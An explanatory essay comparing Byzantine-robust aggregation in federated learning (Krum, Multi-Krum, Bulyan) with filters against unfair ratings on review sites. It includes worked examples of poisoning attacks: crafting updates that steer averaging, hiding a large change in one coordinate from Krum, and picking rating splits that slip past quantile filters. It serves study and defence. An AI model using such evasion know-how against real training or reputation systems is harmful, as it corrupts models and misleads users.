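# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning as an unfair-rating problem

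## Model updates and ratings as reports from strangers

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant computes an update to the model from its own data and sends only that update to a central server, which combines whatever updates arrive into the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and which photos they delete are good training data for a keyboard or photo app but are also private.

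The data stays with the participants, so the server sees only the numbers they send and cannot check how they computed them. A participant with broken software, or with a reason to spoil the model, can send numbers that no honest computation would have produced. Byzantine-robust aggregation methods combine contributions in ways that limit the harm a minority of bad ones can do. Rating sites such as eBay and TripAdvisor have much the same problem. They publish one figure for a seller or a hotel based on scores from strangers, some of whom may work for the business they are rating.

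### A round of federated learning

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. For example, McMahan and colleagues trained networks with 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on some data. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. To lower the loss, training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. If an entry is 1.1 and the multiple is 0.1, the corresponding parameter falls by 0.11.

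One round, in the scheme of McMahan and colleagues, runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants, called clients, and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, in small batches, taking one gradient step per batch and going through the data one or more times.
3. Each client sends back the result.
4. The server combines the results into a new model, and the next round begins.

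Each client sends back an update, which can be a gradient or the change that local training made to the parameters. The two are equivalent when every client takes a single step on all its data, because averaging the gradients and then taking a step gives the same model as letting each client take a step and then averaging the results. Letting clients do more work between rounds reduces communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds that way.

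The aggregation rule combines all the updates of a round into one. Theirs is a weighted average in which a client with 600 training examples counts twice as much as a client with 300. They knew that a real deployment would have to deal with clients that send corrupted updates, but left this problem out of their study.

### A rating system

On a rating site, each buyer gives a score, say from 1 to 5, and the site publishes one number per seller, often the average. Xie and Lui (2018), in *Mathematical Modeling of Product Rating*, treat an honest rating as a random draw from a distribution that reflects both the item's quality and buyers' varying tastes. Honest raters therefore disagree, but the average of many honest ratings settles on a stable value.

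McMahan and colleagues stress that one person's phone never holds a representative sample of everybody's data, so even two honest clients will send different updates. Neither the rating site nor the server can therefore treat disagreement as proof of bad faith.

Xie and Lui consider raters who click at random to avoid the effort of judging, and raters who give the same score whatever the product deserves, for instance because a company pays them to mark down a competitor. In the literature on rating fraud, a rating is unfair only if the rater intends to raise or lower the score, though random clicking also makes an average less accurate.

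### What a Byzantine client may do

The counterpart in federated learning is the Byzantine client. The term comes from distributed computing, where Lamport and colleagues used it in 1982 for components that fail arbitrarily. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) define a Byzantine machine as one that may behave completely arbitrarily and send any message. They expect Byzantine behaviour to be a worse problem in federated learning than in a data centre, because the machines are the data owners' phones and computers, which are less predictable and more vulnerable to coordinated attack.

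*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of this threat that most later work uses. In each round, up to *f* of the *n* clients are Byzantine. (The paper calls the clients "workers", meaning machines that all sample from the same data.) The Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and what every honest client is about to send, and they may collude. The server is reliable, and the honest clients send noisy but unbiased estimates of the true gradient.

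The definition covers more than malice. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the same work, lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in local datasets among the causes, alongside attackers. Including biased local data is awkward because it puts an honest client with unusual data in the same category as an attacker.

Critics have called so strong an opponent unrealistic, particularly where trusted organisations own the machines. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) answer them in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* by comparing an attacker who sends crafted gradients with one who makes up a dataset and then follows the protocol. The second attack is data poisoning, which is much closer to writing fake reviews. Nobody doubts that this kind of attacker exists. Facebook reported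 removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

Their theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each user keeps a personal model tied to a common global one. If an attacker can steer the global model to some target with a convergent sequence of gradients, then for any chosen distance, some dataset steers it to within that distance of the target. The converse also holds. In the proof, the attacker works out which personal model would pull the global one to the target, then keeps that false model fixed and uses it to label a large amount of data. A good personalised system guarantees that any user who supplies enough data will get back the model that the data expresses, so the attacker can use this guarantee, meant for honest users, to make the system learn the false model.

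The theorem assumes convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), so it does not cover the neural networks that McMahan and colleagues trained. It still greatly weakens the objection, because in the setting it covers, an attacker without tampered software can do everything that a persistent gradient attack can do.

### Why averaging fails

If five honest clients report 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 for one coordinate of the update, their mean is 1.12. If two attackers then join, so that *n* = 7 and *f* = 2, and both send 10, the mean rises to 3.66, more than twice the largest honest value. The server's step in that coordinate is now over three times too long.

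That attack is crude, and it needs no knowledge of the other reports. With the knowledge that the Byzantine model grants, one attacker is enough to choose the result exactly. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every linear rule, meaning every rule of the form

*F* = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where the V's are the updates and the λ's are fixed weights, none of them zero. Let U be any vector the attacker likes. The attacker, as client *n*, sends

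Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and *F* comes out equal to U. That is the whole proof. In the example, a lone attacker beside the five honest clients who wants an average of −1 sends −11.6, since (5.6 − 11.6) / 6 = −1. The honest clients agreed that the parameter should go down, and the server moves it up.

The server could cancel the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero, as Blanchard and colleagues remark, but only if it already knew who the attacker was. Yin and colleagues point out that a few Byzantine machines can do significant damage with moderate values, which are harder to detect than extreme ones.

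False reports can distort an average of ratings less than an average of model updates, because the site limits ratings to a fixed scale. Xie and Lui show that raters who all give the same score shift the average by their share of the ratings times the distance between that score and the honest mean, plus or minus an error that shrinks as ratings accumulate. In one of their examples, honest buyers mostly give a product 2 out of 5, and the honest mean is 2.17. If a fifth of all raters are shills who give it 5, the published average rises to about 2.74. Collecting more ratings does not reduce this shift if the shills' share stays the same. On a product with 47 honest ratings, the median count in the Amazon data that Xie and Lui collected, ten fake fives would raise the same mean by about half a star.

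If the published score were the most common one instead of the average, the shills in the same example would have to make up 40.7% of the raters before 5 overtook 2. Below that share, given enough ratings, they would not change the published score. The server cannot use this method directly, because two honest clients will almost never send identical updates, so there is no most common vector to count. It has to look for updates that lie near one another, which requires a definition of "near".

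The server could also impose a scale on updates. Farhadkhani and colleagues describe a personalised system in which the penalty tying each user's model to the global one limits how long an honest gradient can be. The server ignores anything longer, which limits how strongly an attacker can influence the global model. It still cannot tell whether an update of permitted length is honest.

### The correspondence

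The literature on unfair ratings calls it ballot-stuffing when raters push a score up and bad-mouthing when they push it down. In federated learning, "poisoning" covers both directions, whether the attacker corrupts the training data or the update itself.

| Rating site | Federated learning |
|---|---|
| Rater | Client |
| Rating | Update |
| Published score | Aggregate |
| Ballot-stuffing or bad-mouthing | Poisoning |
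| Rater credibility | Client reputation |

Client reputation is a score that the server keeps for each client across rounds and uses to weight or exclude its updates. The last row fits less well than the others because a server that keeps reputations loses a privacy advantage that McMahan and colleagues attributed to averaging. Averaging does not require the server to know who sent which update, so clients could send theirs anonymously.

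Researchers have already built on this comparison. *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2021) uses ideas from crowdsourced prediction and from collaborative filtering, the technique behind many recommendation systems, to infer how far a server should trust each party. *RobustFed* (Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong, 2021) explicitly treats each client as a crowd worker and each model parameter as a task that every worker answers. Its example has three workers and five numerical tasks. On one task, where the true value is 1.72, the workers answer 1.72, 1.70 and 1.90. The plain average is 1.77. A method that estimates each worker's reliability from all five tasks gives 1.72, because the third worker's answers are far from the truth on all of them.

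### Where the two problems differ

A rating is an opinion about a third party, whereas an update is a piece of the model being built. A site that throws out an honest rating loses one opinion of a seller whom others have also judged. If a server throws out an honest update, the model learns nothing from that client's data in that round, and perhaps no other client holds similar data. Caution therefore does more harm in federated learning. A server that always outputs zero, the extreme case given by Yin and colleagues, is perfectly safe from Byzantine clients but learns nothing.

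The false statement is also harder to find in federated learning than in crowdsourcing, where a worker's wrong answer is visible. A client may swap the labels in its own data, such as cats for dogs, and then follow the training procedure exactly. As Tahmasebian and colleagues note, the server receives only the resulting parameters.

A rating is one number or a handful, while an update has as many coordinates as the model has parameters. Suppose an attacker shifts each of 1,663,370 coordinates by 0.01. No single coordinate looks odd, but the update has moved a distance of about 13 (0.01 times the square root of the number of coordinates). Noise in honest updates adds up the same way, so a large distance between two updates is, on its own, weak evidence of an attack.

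The server is better off than a rating site in one respect, because every client in a round normally reports on every parameter. Most raters score only a few items, and some items have hardly any honest raters. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) addresses this sparsity. If no honest voter has scored an item, a single malicious voter sets both its mean and its median. The paper's method pulls the median towards zero, strongly enough that no voter can move any score by more than a limit *L*. If an item's only voter reports a million, the item gets a score of *L*. A federated server that collects a full set of updates each round rarely needs this protection.

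Federated learning also runs in rounds, and each aggregate changes what clients send next. A seller's published score doesn't affect whether a buyer's parcel arrives broken, but an honest client computes its next gradient at the model the last round produced, so a successful attack alters the honest reports that follow it. This can help the server, because after a single bad round on a bowl-shaped loss, the honest gradients point back towards the minimum and later rounds undo the damage. But attackers can also return every round and watch how the model responds.

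Finally, a server can sometimes test whether an update made the model better or worse, while a site usually cannot check a seller's true quality. The test requires suitable data, and both Nguyen and colleagues and Tahmasebian and colleagues design for servers that have none. Such a server can judge reports only by comparing them with each other, as beta filtering does for ratings and Krum does for updates.

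## How rating systems filter unfair ratings

A seller with seven good ratings and one bad one is probably reliable, though eight ratings are limited evidence. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes a method for turning counts of good and bad ratings into a probability, and a well-known filter for unfair ratings builds on it.

### The beta score

Suppose each sale goes well with a fixed but unknown probability *p*, and every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After *r* positive and *s* negative ratings, *p* follows a beta distribution, written Beta(r + 1, s + 1), whose density is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. The seller's score is the mean of that distribution:

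score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Seven positive ratings and one negative give 8/10, or 0.8. A seller without ratings has 0.5, and a single positive rating raises that only to 0.67. The distribution narrows as ratings accumulate, so it also shows how much evidence lies behind the score. (For display, Jøsang and Ismail stretch the score to run from −1 to +1, which makes no difference to the method.)

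The system lets a half-satisfied buyer add 0.5 to both the positive and the negative count. It can also give older ratings less weight by multiplying both counts by a factor below 1 before adding each new rating. With a factor of 0.9, a run of positive ratings never counts as more than ten, however long it is.

The site combines ratings from several raters by adding up the positives and negatives. Ten complaints invented by a competitor therefore count as much as ten real ones.

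### Dropping raters who contradict the total

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter to the system in 2004. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (Zhang, 2012), an undergraduate thesis that tests several such defences, describes the procedure for one seller as follows.

1. Compute the seller's score from the ratings of all raters together.
2. For each rater, form the beta distribution that follows from that rater's own ratings of the seller.
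3. Find the *q* and 1 − *q* quantiles of that distribution. At *q* = 1%, these are the values that *p* falls below with probability 1% and 99%, judging by this rater's ratings alone.
4. Drop the rater if the overall score lies outside those two limits.
5. Recompute the score from the remaining raters, and repeat until nobody else drops out.

Suppose five honest raters each give a seller 8 positive and 2 negative ratings. The total is 40 positive and 10 negative, for a score of 41/52, or 0.79. Two attackers then give 10 negative ratings each, and the score falls to 41/72, or 0.57. Each attacker's own distribution is Beta(1, 11), with a 99% quantile of 0.34. The overall score is far above that, so the filter drops both attackers. Each honest rater's distribution is Beta(9, 3), with 1% and 99% quantiles of 0.43 and 0.96. The overall score lies between them, so all five honest raters stay. The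 score returns to 0.79, and a second pass removes no one else.

If the attackers give 5 positive and 5 negative ratings each, the score is 51/72, or 0.71. Each attacker's distribution is now Beta(6, 6), with a 99% quantile of 0.81. The filter keeps their ratings because 0.71 is below that quantile, so the score doesn't change. It would keep them even if it compared them with the honest score of 0.79, because a buyer with only ten purchases could have had that many bad ones by chance.

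The attackers can do better still if they know the rule.

| Each attacker's ratings (positive, negative) | Score with everyone included | Attacker's 99% quantile | Result | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | 0.57 | 0.34 | Both dropped | 0.79 |
| 2, 8 | 0.63 | 0.57 | Both dropped | 0.79 |
| 3, 7 | 0.65 | 0.66 | Both kept | 0.65 |
| 5, 5 | 0.71 | 0.81 | Both kept | 0.71 |

With ten ratings each, the most harmful split that passes the filter is 3 and 7. It lowers the seller's score by 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the crude attack on a site with no filter. The filter limits the damage, but a patient attacker can still do well over half of it.

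The rule can also exclude loyal customers. An honest buyer with 50 positive ratings for a seller and no negative ones has a 1% quantile of 0.91, so the filter drops this buyer once the overall score is below 0.91. A new account with a single negative rating has a 99% quantile of 0.90, so the filter keeps it at any score below 0.90. At a score of 0.85, the filter therefore drops the loyal buyer but keeps the new account.

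Zhang simulated this weakness in a market where 14 honest buyers and 6 attackers traded for 100 days. An honest and a dishonest seller competed for half of all sales. The filter would score 1 if honest buyers always chose the honest one of these two sellers and −1 if they always chose the dishonest one. It scored 0.84 when the attackers kept their accounts, but −0.48 when each attacker gave one unfair rating a day and returned the next day under a new name. The honest seller led at first, but the dishonest one overtook it around day 45, when the honest buyers' records had grown long.

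Cluster filtering, which Dellarocas proposed in 2000, divides a seller's ratings into a higher and a lower group and discards the higher group as ballot-stuffing. It does not filter out bad-mouthing.

### Weighting raters by their distance from the consensus

A filter that drops raters needs a cut-off, and attackers can adjust their ratings to stay just within it. Iterative filtering instead gives every rater a weight and estimates the weights and the items' scores together. In *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement*, Laureti, Moret and colleagues (2006) begin with equal weights and then repeat three steps.

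1. Set each item's score to the weighted average of its ratings.
2. For each rater, compute *V*, the average squared distance between the rater's ratings and those scores.
3. Give the rater a new weight of 1/V^β, where β is 1 or ½.

With β = 1, a rater who typically misses the consensus by two stars counts a quarter as much as one who misses by one star. With β = ½, the same rater counts half as much. If everyone rates every item, the procedure with β = ½ looks for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Laureti and colleagues show that β = 1 gives the most accurate scores if the raters are unbiased and their true variances are known. In practice, the procedure has to estimate the variances from the same ratings as the scores, so some error remains.

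They also work out what happens when one rater scores every item honestly except a favourite, whose rating the rater inflates by Δ. This raises the favourite's score but also adds Δ² divided by the number of items to the rater's *V*, which lowers the rater's weight. Suppose 100 raters, each with a standard deviation of 1, score 100 items. By their formula with β = 1, inflating the rating by 10 points moves the favourite's score by about 0.05, and inflating it by 20 points moves the score by only 0.04. In a plain average, the shifts would be 0.1 and 0.2. With β = ½, a bigger lie always moves the score a little further, but the shift levels off.

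This protection matters less on a site with five-star ratings, because no lie can exceed 4 points. In the same example, a lie of 4 points leaves the cheater with 86% of an honest rater's weight, so a rater who has judged 99 items fairly can misreport the hundredth and lose little weight.

With the weights of Laureti and colleagues, the procedure may also have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System* (de Kerchove and Van Dooren, 2007) aims to remove this drawback by using a constant minus the rater's average squared distance as the weight. It sketches a proof that the scores then converge to a single solution, provided the constant is large enough to keep every weight nonnegative. A very large constant makes the weights nearly equal, so the scores approach the plain average, while a small one penalizes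 disagreement severely.

One test of iterative filtering used 100,000 ratings that 943 people had given to 1,682 films. The test added 237 spammers, a fifth of the enlarged group, who gave 5 to one favourite film and 1 to everything else. The films' scores changed by a total of 638 under plain averaging and 267 under iterative filtering. With 237 raters who scored at random, the totals were 259 and 182. Repeating the filtering steps mattered because a single pass separated the spammers from the real users poorly.

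De Kerchove and Van Dooren acknowledge that both groups of added raters were easy to tell apart from real users. They expect a cleverer group to rate many films correctly first, then use the trust it has earned to rate a few targets unfairly. They argue that such a group must outnumber a target's honest raters to change its score significantly. They also argue that a site could easily find the group by looking for coordinated ratings, but they did not test such a search. The argument is also weak for an obscure film with three honest ratings, where four accounts would be enough and four similar ratings would hardly stand out.

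### Judging the rating and judging the rater

In the literature on reputation, discounting means ignoring a report or giving it less weight. Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015), in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, distinguish two kinds. Endogenous discounting is based on the ratings themselves and penalises those that deviate from the others or from the user's own experience, while exogenous discounting is based on their source and penalises raters known to be unreliable. The quantile filter and cluster filtering are endogenous. Defences in federated learning divide in the same way, since a server can compare the updates within a round or keep a record of each client, such as a beta score.

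Muller and colleagues regard endogenous discounting as a form of confirmation bias. If nine people loved a film and one hated it, the negative opinion is still evidence, and deleting it leads to overconfidence in the view of the other nine. They illustrate this with a simulation in which a seller's true quality falls into one of ten equal intervals. Each recommender names the right interval half the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. The user rejects any recommendation that the evidence so far makes less than 5% likely.

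The first two recommenders agree on a wrong interval with probability 1/36. The user then tends to reject correct recommendations and accept those that support the mistake, so the error grows with further evidence. Over 10,000 runs, the filter rejected correct recommendations in 15% to 20% of cases. Users who filtered earned less than users who weighed every recommendation, but the difference was fairly small, and filtering was still much better than ignoring recommendations.

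Their argument assumes that raters do not collude, which is a large assumption to make about Byzantine clients. Without collusion, recommenders agree on a wrong answer only by accident, and more recommendations will correct them. Colluding attackers can make all their accounts agree on a wrong answer. The simulation is therefore better evidence that filtering out honest raters does harm than that all ratings should be kept.

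Judging raters by their record avoids penalising someone for one unusual opinion. Jøsang and Ismail's beta system does a version of this by weighting each rating by the rater's own reputation. A positive rating from someone who has received three positive ratings and no negative ones counts as half a rating, and one from a complete newcomer counts as nothing. But this reputation reflects how well someone trades, and a seller who always delivers on time may still lie about a competitor.

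Attackers can also earn a good record on purpose. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making some honest sales first.

Iterative filtering falls between the two approaches. It weights each rater by their record over many items, but it computes that record from the rater's distance to the consensus, so the record is only as reliable as the consensus.

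### When the majority is dishonest

All of these filters except cluster filtering rely on the majority assumption that honest reports outnumber dishonest ones and lie near one another. The ratings themselves cannot confirm this. Laureti and colleagues similarly note that ratings can show at best how raters' biases differ from one another. If every rater is one star too generous, the scores come out one star too high and no rater looks unusual.

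If the assumption fails, the filter helps the attackers. In the quantile example with two honest raters, who each give 8 and 2, and five attackers, who each give 0 and 10, the overall score is 17/72, or 0.24. This is below the honest raters' lower limit of 0.43 but within the attackers' limits, so the filter drops the two honest raters. Filtering therefore lowers the seller's score from 0.24 to 1/52, or 0.02.

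With five honest raters and five attackers, the score is 0.40, which is too low for the honest raters' distribution and too high for the attackers'. If the filter tests everyone against that same score, it drops all ten, and the seller's score returns to 0.5, the same as a newcomer's.

Iterative filtering reverses in the same way, but gradually. Suppose three honest raters give every item a 4 and two attackers give every item a 1. With β = 1, the score starts at the plain average of 2.8 and then moves to 3.31, 3.83 and 3.99. If one honest rater joins the attackers, the score starts at 2.2 and moves to 1.69, 1.17 and 1.01. In both cases the larger group starts closer to the average, so it gains weight and pulls the score closer to its own rating with each repetition.

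Many sites let anyone open as many accounts as they like, so an attacker can create a majority. This is called a Sybil attack. The accounts need to outnumber only the honest raters of the targeted item, so 48 are enough for a product with 47 honest ratings.

The assumption can also fail when everyone is honest, because their reports may still differ widely. A small group of buyers with unusual needs, or of clients with unusual data, can look just like a small group of attackers.

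In Zhang's simulation with 14 attackers and 6 honest buyers, the quantile filter scored −0.98, so honest buyers chose the dishonest seller almost every time. Of two methods that discount ratings according to each rater's record, TRAVOS, which Teacy and colleagues proposed in 2006, scored 0.66, and a personalised model scored 0.84. Both let a buyer check other raters against the buyer's own purchases, which no number of fake accounts can alter. A server with its own trustworthy test data would have a similar advantage.

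They still lost sales early on, when buyers had few purchases to compare. Zhang gives the example of a buyer who trusts each attacker at 0.4 and each honest rater at 0.6. If everyone rates an honest seller once, the 14 attackers still outweigh the 6 honest raters, and the seller's score is 0.41. If the buyer's trust had moved to 0.1 for attackers and 0.9 for honest raters, the score would be 0.73.

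The attackers could best prevent that gap by changing accounts. When the 14 attackers did this every day, both methods scored −1.00, because each new account started with a trust of 0.5 regardless of what its owner had done the day before. Zhang found that most combinations that first discounted raters based on their records and then applied a filter withstood all six simulated attacks, including this one.

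## Krum and Multi-Krum

A server can look for the update that lies closest to the others, even though it cannot pick the most common one. Blanchard and colleagues built an aggregation rule on this idea and named it Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. In the conference version of their paper, they argue that Krum was the first rule for distributed gradient descent with a proof of resilience to Byzantine clients.

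### Why the most central update is not safe

The simplest version of the idea sums the squared distances from each update to all the others and outputs the update with the smallest total. Suppose the server receives the five honest reports used earlier (0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5) and two attackers both send 10. The rule then outputs 1.5, the highest honest report, because the attackers' values pull the choice upward.

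The attackers do much better if one sends 54.4 and the other sends 10. The mean of all seven reports is then exactly 10, and the mean of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. The total for 10 is about 2,366, and the total for the best honest report, 1.5, is about 2,872, so the rule outputs 10. The server will never select the report of 54.4, but that report moves the mean to the second attacker's value. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluders can do this in any number of dimensions and can move the output as far away as they like.

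A lone attacker cannot carry out this attack, because its report would equal the mean of all the reports, including its own, only if it sent the honest mean. The attack also depends on squaring the distances. With unsquared distances and one-dimensional reports, the rule would pick the median, which is 1.2 here.

The server could instead examine every group of *n* − *f* updates and trust the group whose two most distant updates are closest together. The number of groups to check grows from 21 with seven clients and two attackers to about 10 billion with 50 clients and ten attackers.

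### How Krum scores an update

Krum keeps the squared distances but ignores the reports that are far away. For each update, the server

1. computes the squared distance to every other update,
2. keeps the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest of these distances, and
3. adds them up to get the update's score.

Krum then outputs the update with the lowest score. With *n* = 7 and *f* = 2, each report has three neighbours. When both attackers send 10, the scores are as follows.

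| Report | Three nearest reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 (each attacker) | 10, 1.5, 1.2 | 149.69 |

Krum outputs 1.0, close to the honest mean of 1.12, while plain averaging gave 3.66. If one attacker changes its report to 54.4, the honest reports' scores stay the same, because 54.4 is not a near neighbour of any other report. The attacker at 10 now scores about 229, and Krum still outputs 1.0.

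Krum needs slightly more than an honest majority. The proof of its resilience requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so seven clients can include at most two attackers. Suppose there are three, all sending 10, and the server sets *f* = 3. Krum then scores each report on its distance to only its two nearest neighbours. Each attacker's nearest neighbours are the other two attackers, at distance zero, so the attackers score 0 and Krum selects one of their reports, although four of the seven clients are honest. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the bound is the best possible.

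Most of the computing time goes into calculating the distances between updates. There are about *n*²/2 pairs of updates and each distance takes *d* subtractions, where *d* is the number of parameters, so the time grows as O(*n*²*d*). For 100 clients and the larger digit-recognition network of McMahan and colleagues, that is about 8 billion subtractions a round, roughly 50 times the number of additions needed to average the updates. The time grows only linearly with *d*, which matters because *d* is far larger than *n*.

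### Why a winning attacker must be close to honest updates

Krum does not guarantee that the winner is honest. An attacker can win, but only from a position near honest updates.

An honest update has *n* − *f* − 2 neighbours, so *f* + 1 of the other updates are not its neighbours. At most *f* of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and every Byzantine neighbour must be at least as close as that honest non-neighbour. Distances between honest updates therefore limit how high an honest score can go, whatever the attackers send. If Krum selects a Byzantine update, that update's score is also within this limit. At least *n* − 2*f* − 2 of its neighbours are honest, and the condition on *n* makes that number at least one. Its distances to those honest neighbours count towards its score, so it cannot be far from them.

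In the example, the report of 1.0 scores 0.09 using honest neighbours alone, and attackers could only lower that score by moving closer to it. At least two of an attacker's three neighbours are honest. For an attacker's report to be selected, its squared distances to those two must total at most 0.09, which rules out any value above 1.5. If both attackers send 1.49, they score 0.084 and Krum selects 1.49, a third above the honest mean.

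### What the guarantee requires

Blanchard and colleagues call the property they prove (α, *f*)-Byzantine resilience. They assume that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient *g*. For an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, a rule *F* is (α, *f*)-resilient if, whatever the *f* Byzantine clients send,

⟨E*F*, *g*⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖*g*‖² > 0

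and if the second, third and fourth moments of its output's length stay within limits set by the moments of honest updates. E*F* is the average output over the sampling noise, ⟨ , ⟩ is the scalar product and ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient. The first condition means that the output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. The second prevents rare, enormous outputs from undoing the progress.

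Krum has this property if 2*f* + 2 < *n* and

η(*n*, *f*) · √*d* · σ < ‖*g*‖

where

η(*n*, *f*) = √( 2 ( *n* − *f* + [ *f*(*n* − *f* − 2) + *f*²(*n* − *f* − 1) ] / (*n* − 2*f* − 2) ) )

Here σ is the typical noise in one coordinate of an honest update, so √*d* · σ is the typical length of the noise in the whole update. Sin α is the left side of the inequality divided by the right. If the left side is nine tenths of the right, the theorem guarantees only a tenth of the progress that the true gradient would give.

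With 100 clients and 10 attackers, η is about 20.8, so the true gradient must be more than 20 times as long as the noise. Clients can reduce the noise by averaging over more training examples, but it falls only with the square root of the number of examples. If the noise from a single example is as long as the gradient, each client needs a batch of at least 431 examples.

Large models make this harder because noise accumulates over all the parameters. A parameter whose true gradient is close to zero but whose estimates fluctuate adds noise but adds almost nothing to ‖*g*‖. The problem gets worse late in training, because the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches a minimum, while the sampling noise generally remains. Once the gradient is a tenth of its earlier length, the same clients need batches of about 43,000 examples, far more than a phone with 600 examples can supply.

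Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit the noise to bias the server's choice where the gradient is shorter than η · √*d* · σ. They prove that the gradient goes to zero, but the proof assumes that the gradient is longer than this threshold at every point the model might visit. They therefore interpret the result as showing only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, and that the size of this region depends on the noise.

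The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For seven clients and two attackers, η is 7.35, and the honest reports in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the theorem applies only if the gradient is above 1.9. The honest mean is 1.12, yet Krum handled the crude attack well. The formula also gives an η of 14.1 for 100 clients with no attackers, which suggests that the proof is quite loose.

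### A large change in one coordinate

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argue in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that convergence is not enough, even where it is guaranteed. A neural network's loss surface has many flat regions, some of which correspond to poor models. An attacker who can steer training into one of those regions can produce a poor model without preventing convergence.

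An attacker can exploit Krum's use of Euclidean distance, which adds up small differences over all coordinates and so can hide a large difference in one. In the network with 1,663,370 parameters, if the noise in each coordinate of an honest update is 0.01, an honest update lies about 12.9 from the true gradient, and the squared distance between two honest updates is about 333. An attacker who knows the honest updates can send something very close to the true gradient, with 10 added to a single coordinate. The squared distance from this update to an honest one is about 166 + 100 = 266, which is less than the distance of 333 between two honest updates.

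The attacker's update is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum selects it. This shifts one parameter by a thousand times its normal noise. In this example, a single attacker can shift the parameter by up to about 12.9, which is √*d* times σ, so this limit grows with the size of the model. A rating filter that compares scores for one seller doesn't have this weakness, because a single score has no other coordinates that could hide an error.

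El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with Bulyan, which works in two stages.

1. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, runs Krum again on the rest, and continues until it has selected *n* − 2*f* updates.
2. For each coordinate separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the *n* − 4*f* values closest to that median, a form of trimmed mean.

With 100 clients and 10 attackers, the first stage keeps 80 updates and the second averages 60 values per coordinate. Even if all ten attackers survive the first stage with their one enormous coordinate, at least 70 of the 80 values for that coordinate are honest, so the median lies among them and the server discards the ten extreme values in the second stage. El Mhamdi and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee than Krum's, under which every coordinate of the output should be within a distance of order 1/√*d* of the same coordinate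 in some honest update.

Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers than Krum because it requires *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3. A server with 100 clients can withstand at most 24 attackers under this condition, compared with 48 under Krum's. Bulyan also needs a long gradient, as Krum does. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives both rules the same noise condition, with the same η. Bulyan does not stop attackers who shift many coordinates by small amounts, as Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg found in *A Little Is Enough* (2019).

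### One reviewer's score

A rating site that used Krum would publish the score of its most typical reviewer and ignore everyone else. Shills who all gave 5 to a mediocre hotel would have little effect as long as honest guests agreed on something lower. But readers would get only one guest's opinion, influenced by the chance events of that guest's stay, even though the site had a hundred opinions.

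Averaging mostly removes such accidents, since the noise in the mean of 90 independent honest updates is about 9.5 times smaller in norm than the noise in a single update. Krum loses nearly all of this reduction in a large model, where every honest update lies at about the same distance from the true gradient and even the most typical one is almost as noisy as the others. It uses the other clients' gradients only to choose which update to keep. Guests with unusual needs also lose all influence, since the most typical reviewer is never one of them.

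Multi-Krum discards fewer updates than Krum by averaging the *m* updates with the lowest scores. In the seven-report example, *m* = 3 gives the mean of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which is 1.1. With *m* = 5, the server averages all five honest reports and gets 1.12. Like cluster filtering for ratings, Multi-Krum keeps some reports and drops the rest, but it can drop reports at either the high or the low end.

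Blanchard and colleagues first described a version of Multi-Krum that runs Krum *m* times and removes the winner each time, which takes *m* times as much computation. They suggested scoring the updates only once but had no proof for that version, which is what people now usually mean by Multi-Krum. A reviewer of their conference paper objected that its Multi-Krum experiment set *m* = *n* − *f*, as if the server knew the number of attackers. The objection also applies to some extent to Krum, since the server must choose *f* before it can count neighbours.

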